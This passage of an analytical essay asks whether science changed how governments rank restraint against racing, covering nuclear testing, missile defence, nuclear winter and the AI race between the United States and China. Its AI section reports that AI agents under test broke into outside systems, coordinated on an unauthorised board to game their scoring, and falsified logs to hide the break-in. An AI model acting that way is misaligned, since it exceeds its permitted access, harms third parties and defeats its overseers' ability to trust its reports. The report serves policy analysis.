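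Still, the science helped make clean energy cheap. In 2000, when solar power cost many times as much as coal power, Germany guaranteed high prices to producers of solar power, partly because of concern about the climate. The guarantees created a large market, and manufacturers' costs fell as they expanded to supply it. The assessments probably persuaded only a few governments to pay for restraint early, but those governments' spending changed the payoffs for everyone else, much as Haas thinks the United States and DuPont did over ozone.

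Sunstein predicted in 2007 that the United States would ratify a climate treaty only if the perceived costs fell or the perceived benefits rose. The cost of clean energy has since fallen sharply, yet the country has left the treaties it had joined. One reason may be that it has become the world's largest producer of oil and gas, so it has more to lose from restraint than it did in 2007. Cheap solar panels also don't compensate anyone for closing a working coal plant or leaving oil in the ground, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were still rising in 2025. But low costs can produce some restraint even where leaders dismiss the danger. Texas, whose state government has fought federal climate rules for years, generates more wind power than any other American state.

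## Did knowledge of nuclear war's effects change what the nuclear powers wanted?

Governments that argued over CFCs and carbon emissions were mostly worried about money. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that falling behind in nuclear weapons could mean defeat or destruction, so they more closely resemble the rivals in the earlier models. Scientists brought their leaders three important arguments about these weapons: that fallout from tests was harming people, that missile defences would speed up the arms race, and that a nuclear war could cool the planet.

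### Fallout and the test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded over the Pacific with about two and a half times the expected force. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crewman died. Over the next few years, researchers traced strontium-90, a radioactive element that the body stores in bone, from the test sites into milk and children's teeth. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN an appeal to end nuclear testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

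President Eisenhower at first heard mainly from opponents of a test ban, such as the physicist Edward Teller. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, he brought a committee of scientists into the White House, and in 1958 they advised him that a ban would serve American interests. They reasoned partly that a ban would preserve the American lead in weapon design, so it offered a military advantage as well as relief from fallout.

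Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then asked experts whether anyone could verify a ban. At the Conference of Experts in Geneva that summer, scientists from eight countries agreed that about 170 stations on land and ten ships could detect underground explosions as small as five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the autumn and began to negotiate a treaty.

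More research then made a complete ban harder to reach. New American tests produced weaker seismic signals than the experts had assumed, so the network would have been unable to distinguish many more small earthquakes from explosions. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge cavity could muffle its signal by a factor of up to 300. The Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites, and by early 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev, who saw inspection as a cover for spying, offered two or three.

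Khrushchev had also heard the case against testing from Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Sakharov estimated in 1958 that each megaton exploded in the air would eventually cause about 10,000 deaths. He recalled in his memoirs that when he objected to new tests in 1961, Khrushchev told him in front of colleagues to leave politics to the politicians. The Soviet Union resumed testing that September and soon set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed atmospheric testing the following April.

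In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed no inspectors, because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. Underground tests stayed legal because they released little fallout and the two sides had not agreed on inspections. The weapons laboratories also wanted to keep working, and President Kennedy promised his military chiefs a vigorous underground programme in return for their support. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before.

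Fallout gave governments a reason to move their tests underground, but a much weaker reason to stop testing. Suppose a government loses 0.5 in delay and expense by moving its tests underground, and each side's fallout harms both sides by 0.3. A government that moves alone loses 0.5 to avoid 0.3 of harm, but if both move, each loses 0.5 and avoids 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which a treaty can resolve if each side would quickly see the other cheat and could resume its own tests above ground. Giving up testing altogether would also have meant giving up new weapons, which both governments still wanted.

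Concern about fallout explains the terms of the test ban treaty better than its timing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and American protesters had made fallout a political issue. Kennedy also worried about China, which had not yet tested a bomb. In July 1963 he privately told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Kennedy spoke of children with leukaemia when he presented the treaty on television, but his instructions to Harriman suggest that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons mattered to him at least as much as fallout.

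Governments adopted a comprehensive test ban in 1996. It can't take effect because it still lacks ratification from nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, as ETV Bharat's *UN Spotlights Nuclear Weapon States' Refusal To Ratify Test Ban Treaty* (2026) reports. Even so, countries have conducted fewer than a dozen nuclear tests in the past three decades. The United States gives up fairly little by not testing, since it has data from more than a thousand tests and can simulate explosions on computers. In late 2025, both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing.

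### Missile defence

The case against missile defence depended more on strategic reasoning than on any physical discovery. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, a surprise attack by either would destroy 90% of the other's, and one side builds a defence that can stop 100. That side could then attack first and stop all 100 missiles the other had left to retaliate with.

| What the rival does | Missiles fired at the defended country | Missiles that get through |
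|---|---|---|
| Attacks first | 1,000 | 900 |
| Retaliates after a surprise attack | 100 | 0 |

A defence that can stop 100 missiles is nearly useless to a country attacked with 1,000, but very useful to one that strikes first and leaves its rival with only 100. To be able to land 100 missiles in retaliation, the rival must double its force to 2,000, so that 200 survive. In a crisis, it may also be tempted to fire its missiles before it loses them. American scientists added that decoys and extra warheads would cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them.

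Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so their expectations depended on theories developed by a community of American experts. He describes this community as several factions that shared some ground against common rivals, and he thinks politicians selected some of its ideas, which then spread to other countries. The argument against missile defence was politically useful to Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, because his military chiefs were pressing him to build an expensive system that he thought the Soviet Union could overwhelm.

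The argument reached Soviet scientists partly through the Pugwash conferences, which had brought researchers from both blocs together since 1957. When the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented it at a conference in India in 1964, their Soviet colleagues doubted that protecting one's own people could be provocative. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, took the same view when he met President Johnson and McNamara in June 1967. A month later, Sakharov wrote to the Communist Party leadership supporting the American proposal to limit defences and asked to publish an article about it, but the leadership refused. By the end of 1970, however, Soviet negotiators were themselves proposing a treaty that would limit only missile defences.

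The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, credits much of this reversal to Soviet scientists who learned the argument from Americans and took it to their leaders. He adds that Soviet leaders were hard to reach but could act quickly once persuaded. Sakharov's letter shows that the argument had reached the leadership before the policy changed, but not that it convinced them.

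Soviet leaders also had more practical reasons to change their minds. Their engineers were building a defence around Moscow that couldn't cope with missiles carrying several warheads. In 1969 an American system called Safeguard survived in the Senate by a single vote, and the Soviet Union faced a contest with a richer country that had better computers. A treaty would let it stop the American programme by limiting one of its own that wasn't working well. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's creators and supporters served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. If so, officials could support it without agreeing about why defences were a problem.

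The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two defended sites, which a later protocol reduced to one. The United States shut its site in 1976, while the Soviet Union kept the one around Moscow. The two countries kept competing in offensive weapons, although some supporters had hoped that limiting defences would end that competition. Both put more warheads on each missile, and their combined number of strategic warheads roughly doubled over the next ten years.

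The United States later changed its mind about missile defences. In 1983 President Reagan announced research into a defence meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it did in June 2002. Bush argued that Russia was no longer an enemy and that the country needed protection from terrorists and small hostile states. He could have accepted McNamara's view of defences against a large arsenal and still wanted a defence against a handful of missiles.

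Russia called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake, but the two countries had just agreed to reduce their deployed warheads, so the predicted arms race did not follow immediately. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons for evading American defences and blamed the withdrawal for them. He had a motive to blame the United States, but scientists had warned of roughly this reaction in the 1960s. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a defence of the whole United States, this time against major powers as well as small ones.

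### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the continents. They estimated that inland temperatures would fall to between −15°C and −25°C after a 5,000-megaton war, and that even 100 megatons on cities might cause severe cooling. Soviet modellers reported similar results that year. Sagan presented the findings to the American public and Congress, and the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who later advised Mikhail Gorbachev, publicised them in Moscow.

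If the calculations were right, a country could destroy all its rival's missiles in a first strike, suffer no retaliation and still starve. But both governments already expected a nuclear war to bring retaliation with thousands of warheads. For leaders who believed that, nuclear winter was a further reason to avoid a war they already wanted to avoid.

Some later estimates were milder and others more severe. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed climate model and found much milder cooling, which became known as "nuclear autumn". From 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues found that the cooling could last for years and that even a war between India and Pakistan could damage harvests worldwide. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, calculated that such a war would send far less soot into the upper atmosphere than Robock's group assumed. A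 2022 study led by Lili Xia estimated that more than five billion people could die of famine after a war between the United States and Russia. Much of the disagreement is about how cities would burn.

Reagan took some notice of the research. In a February 1985 newspaper interview, he compared nuclear winter to a nineteenth-century summer that a volcanic eruption had ruined. But he had said in April 1982, before the first paper on the subject appeared, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In October 1983 he wrote in his diary that a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas had depressed him, and he concluded in the same entry that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent. In 1985 his defense department told Congress that nuclear winter, if real, supported existing policy, including research on missile defense.

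Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that knowing about nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. This was a flattering explanation, given more than a decade later. Notes from October 1986, when he was preparing to meet Reagan in Reykjavik, show him giving colleagues a different reason. He warned that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities.

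Economic strain can't be the whole explanation either, because the economy had been stagnating under earlier Soviet leaders who kept building weapons. The change came after Gorbachev took office in 1985, and he was more willing than his predecessors to see the arms race as a danger to the Soviet Union. Public protest probably mattered more in the West. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, which gave Reagan a political reason to negotiate, though he had already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons before then.

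Force levels are a better test than speeches because they can be compared with a specific threshold. Sagan suggested that serious climatic effects might begin at roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, and he urged the United States and the Soviet Union to go below that. A 1987 treaty eliminated their intermediate-range missiles, which carried a small share of their warheads. The START treaty of 1991 still allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to a little over 12,000, but much of that reduction followed the end of the Cold War, and the total is still far above Sagan's range.

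### The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war

The UN last studied the effects of nuclear war in 1988. In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed a new panel of 21 scientists, and the General Assembly approved it that December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. The nuclear powers were divided in the vote (UN General Assembly, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research*, 2024).

| Vote | Nuclear-armed states |
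|---|---|
| For | China |
| Against | Britain, France, Russia |
| Abstained | India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Did not vote | United States |

The United States had abstained in an earlier committee vote. France and Britain urged other NATO members to oppose the panel, according to *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) by Reaching Critical Will, which campaigned for the panel. No other NATO member voted against it, and Germany, Italy and Norway were among those in favour.

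Riley gave the committee Britain's reasons in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*. He said that governments had known the facts for decades and that a panel could produce no "new" evidence, and he objected to the panel's cost and unclear aims. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* does not list Russia among the countries that explained their votes in the committee.

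Riley is right that leaders have long known that a nuclear war would be terrible, but they may know much less about how the harm would spread. A 2023 review by the US National Academies, cited in *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war* (Diaz-Maurin, 2024), found that the Pentagon's models focus on immediate effects and military objectives, so they give only a partial account of the consequences. The review called for better knowledge of fires, damage to modern cities, climatic effects and social consequences. These gaps matter most to a government that thinks it could keep a nuclear war small.

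The National Academies published a second assessment in 2025, on environmental effects. They found large uncertainties at each stage, from the fires to their effects on climate and food supplies, and recommended more research. Diaz-Maurin reports that the physicist Zia Mian considered this study too limited before it appeared, because it left out radioactive fallout. The UN panel has a wider remit that includes fallout, public health, agriculture and the world economy.

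Nuclear powers may also have a strategic reason to reject such research in public. In 2023 Christopher Yeaw, of a research institute that US Strategic Command sponsors, told the National Academies that Russia and China must not think environmental concerns had left the United States "self-deterred". If rivals believed that fear of nuclear winter would stop the country from retaliating, its threats would no longer deter them. So a government could accept the science in private and still play it down in public. Robock takes Yeaw's statement as an admission that deterrence depends on pretending the weapons are usable.

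China's vote for the panel doesn't show that it wants fewer weapons. Diaz-Maurin quotes Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, who thinks the vote helped China look responsible and may ease pressure on the country to explain its nuclear expansion. Zhao does not expect the study to change Chinese policy soon, but thinks it could help over time by bringing civilian experts into debates that the military dominates.

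The panel has not yet reported. Its chair told the UN in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025) that it first met in September 2025 and divided its work among groups on physical effects, direct harm to people and ecosystems, and wider economic and social effects. It consulted governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described its work as continuing in November. The General Assembly will consider the final report in 2027.

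Some people involved in the panel already have a conclusion in mind. The Japan Times quotes its co-deputy chair, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, as hoping to show nuclear states that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". Even the estimate of five billion deaths falls well short of extinction. Governments that doubt the panel's independence could use such statements to dismiss more careful findings.

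### Avoiding a war and wanting the weapons

This history shows little sign that scientists changed the nuclear powers' basic preferences. American and Soviet leaders wanted to avoid a nuclear war before they knew much about fallout or nuclear winter, and they still wanted to be able to threaten one afterwards. Fallout research changed how they competed by making atmospheric tests unwelcome. Missile defence offers the best evidence that scientists changed leaders' beliefs about what a weapon would achieve, but cost and technical failure pushed Soviet leaders in the same direction, and later American presidents drew different conclusions.

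Knowledge of nuclear war's effects may have done more to discourage leaders from using nuclear weapons than from owning them. A leader who learns that a war would be worse than expected has more reason to avoid starting one, but may also think that a large arsenal is the best way to prevent one. Reagan's diary entry shows him reasoning in a similar way. It's hard to say how much the science contributed to the absence of nuclear war, because fear of retaliation would have had the same effect.

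Limits on arsenals have depended more on relations between governments than on what scientists knew. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement. UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) reports the General Assembly president's warning that those arsenals now have no binding limits for the first time since 1972. Both governments know far more about the effects of nuclear war than they did in 1972.

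## Have the governments that lead in AI changed their rankings?

In November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most capable AI systems. The United States and China, which lead the field, both signed. By the end of November 2026, neither had announced a limit on how capable its companies' systems could become, but they had agreed to warn each other about serious AI accidents.

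### What the declarations and institutes showed

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. In their model, this fear makes a moratorium more attractive. They first cite two public appeals from 2023. More than 30,000 people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest systems, and hundreds of researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In a poll that year, 61% of Americans thought AI endangered humanity.

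Roussel and colleagues infer from government actions beginning in October 2023 that fear of losing control had become "a concrete driver of state policy". That month, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the federal government. The Bletchley meeting followed within days, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, and several governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link such institutes in a network.

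These steps show that officials took the danger seriously enough to study it, but none of them required a government to slow down. Biden's order let companies build whatever they liked as long as they reported on it. Two weeks before he signed it, his administration tightened controls on chip exports to China, and a year later he told national security agencies to protect the American lead. In the earlier worked example, a government whose estimate of the danger rose from 2% to 8% would have good reason to fund research and sign declarations but would still race.

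Roussel and colleagues published in May 2026, but their specific examples of government action stop two years earlier. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025 and soon made American dominance in the field official policy. The following month, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused to.

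The American institute survived, but its purpose changed. Its director left in February 2025, and Rendall and colleagues note that mass dismissals of recently hired federal staff also affected people working on AI safety. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests whether AI systems could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and it now also assesses Chinese systems for security risks. The administration's July 2025 plan for AI, titled *Winning the Race*, called for more research on how to control AI systems. The government therefore still wanted to reduce the dangers it recognised while staying ahead in AI.

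### How governments received the science

The Bletchley meeting also led to the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. It assesses evidence about several dangers, including loss of control, and makes no policy recommendations. The United States took part in the first edition, published in January 2025. China, Britain and the European Union backed the second in February 2026. The United States declined to, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine, but its reason is unclear.

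The American government explained its opposition to a UN scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote, then voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to appoint its 40 members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China voted in favour, as did many American allies. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

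She objected to the UN's role, and would have done so whatever the panel concluded about the danger, whereas Trump dismissed the danger itself when he called climate change a con job. A government that distrusts the UN might still listen to its own scientists, such as those at the American institute. But the institute concentrates on misuse and foreign threats, so officials who relied on it alone might learn less about loss of control than they would from Bengio's report.

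China's support for both the report and the UN panel is weak evidence that its ranking has changed. Supporting them required China to give up almost nothing and made it look responsible compared with the United States. China had also voted for the UN panel on nuclear war while enlarging its own arsenal.

The European Union has gone further than either. Since August 2025 its law has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice includes loss of control among them. But a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed other duties for uses of AI that the EU considers high-risk until December 2027 and August 2028. European companies are some way behind the American and Chinese leaders, so the EU gives up less by restraining the most powerful systems.

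Britain's Labour government kept the AI safety institute that its Conservative predecessor founded, but renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but its September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill to introduce them. Britain still funds research on the danger but has not committed itself to restraint.

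### The agents that broke into other systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could hack when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they were not supposed to have. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test would score them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* adds that the agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

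Other cases soon became public. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. According to VOA, Australia said an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

Scientists had warned for years that AI systems might act outside their instructions, but these incidents had identifiable victims, and companies and outside investigators confirmed many of the details. The incidents could reasonably change the beliefs of a government that had doubted the warnings. The government in the earlier example was unsure whether the risk of disaster was 5% or 20%, and its overall estimate was 6.5%. If a break-in of this kind is three times as likely when the risk is high, one incident should raise that estimate to 8.75%, and a second independent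 one should raise it to 12.5%, above the 10% crossover.

But two break-ins by one company's agents are hardly independent, and they also showed how capable the agents had become. If that evidence of their capability raised the value of winning from 1 to 1.5, the crossover would rise to about 14%, and the government would still rank racing alone first.

Some of the companies reacted by slowing down. OpenAI paused part of its training in August and again in September. An open letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, had brought the speed of development into public debate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination across the industry, and eventually cooperation between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself.

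President Trump did not change his ranking. By 14 September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States would stay ahead of China and everyone else. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, around the time of the September summit with China, he told reporters he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A president could give that reason even if he accepted a fairly high estimate of the danger, as long as he thought losing the lead was worse.

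Two weeks later, Trump shifted his position slightly. On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using the name he prefers for AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On the same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules earlier that month, so the government settled for less regulation than one of the companies had requested.

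The accord might make accidents less likely, but it does not limit how capable an American system can become or how quickly a company may build it. This fits Tan's prediction that small disasters won't slow the race. So far, companies have been more willing to pause in response to the incidents than governments have been to impose a pause.

### An agreement to talk about accidents

The United States and China reached their own agreement four days before the accord. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official versions, which are nearly identical. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November, while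 the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The incidents seem to have influenced what the two sides discussed. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had talked about how to communicate about uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel.

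Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on incidents that cause physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The White House did not say in its announcement who would run the channel or which incidents it would cover. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

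Two governments can both want a channel like this even if each is determined to win. If an American company's agents accidentally attacked a Chinese power station, China might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate. A warning would help both sides avoid that, and neither would have to slow its AI development to send one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason and continued the arms race. In terms of the simple games, the channel is close to a harmony game, though the larger contest around it may still be a prisoner's dilemma.

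The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue and he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Reports of the summit describe the presidents discussing AI but no separate working session of experts. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the summit, but there was no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

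Trump sounded more worried in November than he had in September. According to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, he told NBC that he and Xi were very concerned about AI and thought at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When the interviewer asked what those safeguards would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

The most specific result concerned weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports an interview in which Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This appears to widen Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither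 government has explained how the new understanding would work or be monitored. They would also have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a human must do.

Each government may want its own commanders in charge whatever the other does, in which case the agreement requires no sacrifice. If automated forces won battles because they reacted faster, each government would be tempted to break the agreement, and without monitoring neither could tell whether the other had. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese organisations rent. Bessent also argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

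### Whether China is racing

Chinese officials have spoken about loss of control more consistently than American ones. In October 2023 China published an AI governance initiative that called for keeping AI under human control. A 2024 safety framework from a national standards committee listed the possibility of AI one day seeking power and trying to take control from humans. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared developing AI without safeguards to driving fast without reliable brakes. Xi told Trump in September 2026 that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). He repeated the message in Shenzhen, according to a Chinese state news agency report cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

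Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see no public statements or conduct that suggest it, and much less secrecy than surrounded the first nuclear weapons. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that people associated with the United States had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story that China is racing. China's policy has mostly encouraged businesses and public services to use AI. Its leading companies also publish many of their models for anyone to download, which they would be unlikely to do if they were pursuing a secret lead.

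Others read the evidence differently. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Roussel and colleagues recount that critics of a moratorium point to Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel that China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up. Alibaba's plans do not show conclusively what the Chinese government wants, but the government has not stopped the company.

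The same facts about chips can support either reading. American officials have let China buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not leading chip, and Bessent says Chinese orders have been few. A government in a hurry would presumably buy every chip it could. Bessent thinks China is holding back because it wants to build its own chip industry, which might put it in a better position to race later. He may be right, but he has a political interest in showing that American policy has not helped China.

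China's position in the race makes its calls for restraint hard to interpret. In the earlier example of deadlock, the leader has an 80% chance of winning a mutual race. The laggard's expected payoff from that race would be −0.6 even with no danger, so it would prefer mutual restraint. The leader would prefer to race unless it put the chance of disaster above 6.25%. The country behind would therefore have reason to call for restraint, and the country ahead would have reason to resist it, even if both estimated the danger equally.

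Chinese officials may be sincere in these statements, since they could both fear losing control and see an advantage in slowing the United States. But we can't tell from the statements alone how China would rank the outcomes if it took the lead.

### What players do in simulated races

Governments have never faced this choice before, so some researchers have asked people to act it out. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, which they describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Players usually form four teams, two representing governments such as the United States and China and two representing technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policies and decides which AI research to fund, without knowing the other teams' choices. It can keep its own decisions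 secret. The facilitator then announces what happens, and the teams continue towards AI that could radically transform society.

Most sessions had between 8 and 12 players. Players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people working in AI development or policy, or training to do so. Five sessions, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI.

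The players tended to race. American companies usually sided with the United States and Chinese companies with China. Companies emphasised safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Spying was common, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so a winner might have to share the gains. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its system.

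Teams did agree to slow down, but usually only after governments took more control of the companies. Players struggled to trust each other and often used deception. American elections disrupted long-term plans, while the teams playing China were generally more consistent in trying to reduce the risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that good outcomes nearly always required coordination between players with strong reasons to compete.

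The game can't show how governments rank the outcomes, because its designers decided how each team could win and when everyone lost. It might show what people do once they have such a ranking, but even then it has serious limitations. The three facilitators had helped design the game, decided what happened when players tried something new, and later wrote the paper. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions and relied partly on memory for the rest. The game was also intended to teach players about catastrophic risk.

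The players may also have been poor substitutes for the officials they portrayed. None of the in-person sessions took place in China, and most took place in Britain. Even American players found it difficult to switch between playing presidents of different parties. So a player in Cambridge may be a poor guide to what Xi would do, and the apparent consistency of the Chinese teams may reflect what Western players expected of China.

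Running the games changed the facilitators' views. They became more worried that a race would lead to war, and more willing to accept China winning it, especially if an agreement guaranteed Western countries their autonomy. They revised their ranking of outcomes after watching many simulated races go badly, without any new scientific finding. Nobody knows whether officials would react the same way, but a simulation with officials from both countries could be worth trying.

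### The four kinds of evidence

The table applies the four kinds of evidence described earlier to the two leading governments.

| Evidence | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private records | no internal documents yet public that link the risk of losing control to a decision | the same, although party material has urged officials to put safety before unrestrained growth |
| Something given up | no cap on capability; lost chip sales to China, in order to stay ahead | no cap on capability; few purchases of available American chips, for disputed reasons |
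| Restraint when the rival races | none | support for international science continues, at little cost |
| Persistence under new leaders | Biden's order revoked after less than 15 months; the institute continues with a different purpose | no change of leader since 2023 |

The United States gave up chip sales to slow its rival and keep racing, so a government's willingness to lose money doesn't by itself show that it has come to prefer restraint. Earlier US decisions to loosen some of the same controls don't show that preference either. Rendall and colleagues cite them as signs that the government has not consistently tried to win a race, but it may have wanted the revenue, or hoped to keep China dependent on American technology.

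American officials mostly believe that China is racing. If they are sincere, they would race whether they most wanted to win or, as in a stag hunt, most wanted both sides to hold back. Their conduct therefore doesn't show which outcome they rank first, even if China isn't racing. In that case, better intelligence about China could lead the United States to hold back without any change in its ranking. If the United States kept racing anyway, that would suggest that its ranking had been the obstacle.

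The EU does somewhat better on how it acts when a rival is unrestrained, since it has kept binding duties for the most powerful models while the United States removed some of its own rules. Britain does better on persistence. Neither is one of the two governments whose restraint would matter most, and the EU's postponement of other duties suggests that it will accept only limited disadvantage while others race.

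### Science, incidents and bargaining

Scientific assessments probably did most to change policy in 2023. Governments set up institutes and commissioned an international report after prominent researchers warned them, and before any AI system had caused a disaster. But the public success of chatbots had also frightened voters, and Britain hoped to become a centre for AI safety. The assessments then improved while American support for them declined. Science alone can't explain what happened after 2024, and the change of president fits the timing much better.

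The incidents are the best explanation for the new channel. Officials mentioned uncontrolled agents before the September summit, only weeks after outside investigators had described what such agents had done. A government can know that agents might escape and still see no need for a telephone line until some do. The incidents explain the rest of the agreement less well. American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, so the new dialogue partly restored an earlier one. The presidents' agreement on military decisions also built on the one from 2024.

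Bargaining clearly affected the timing of the talks. American and Chinese officials discussed trade and AI together before the September summit, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). By November China also wanted to prevent further chip restrictions and had reason to be agreeable on other subjects. It would lose little by promising to cooperate on AI safety. Trump wanted more Chinese purchases from American farmers, and he could present any agreement with Xi as a success.

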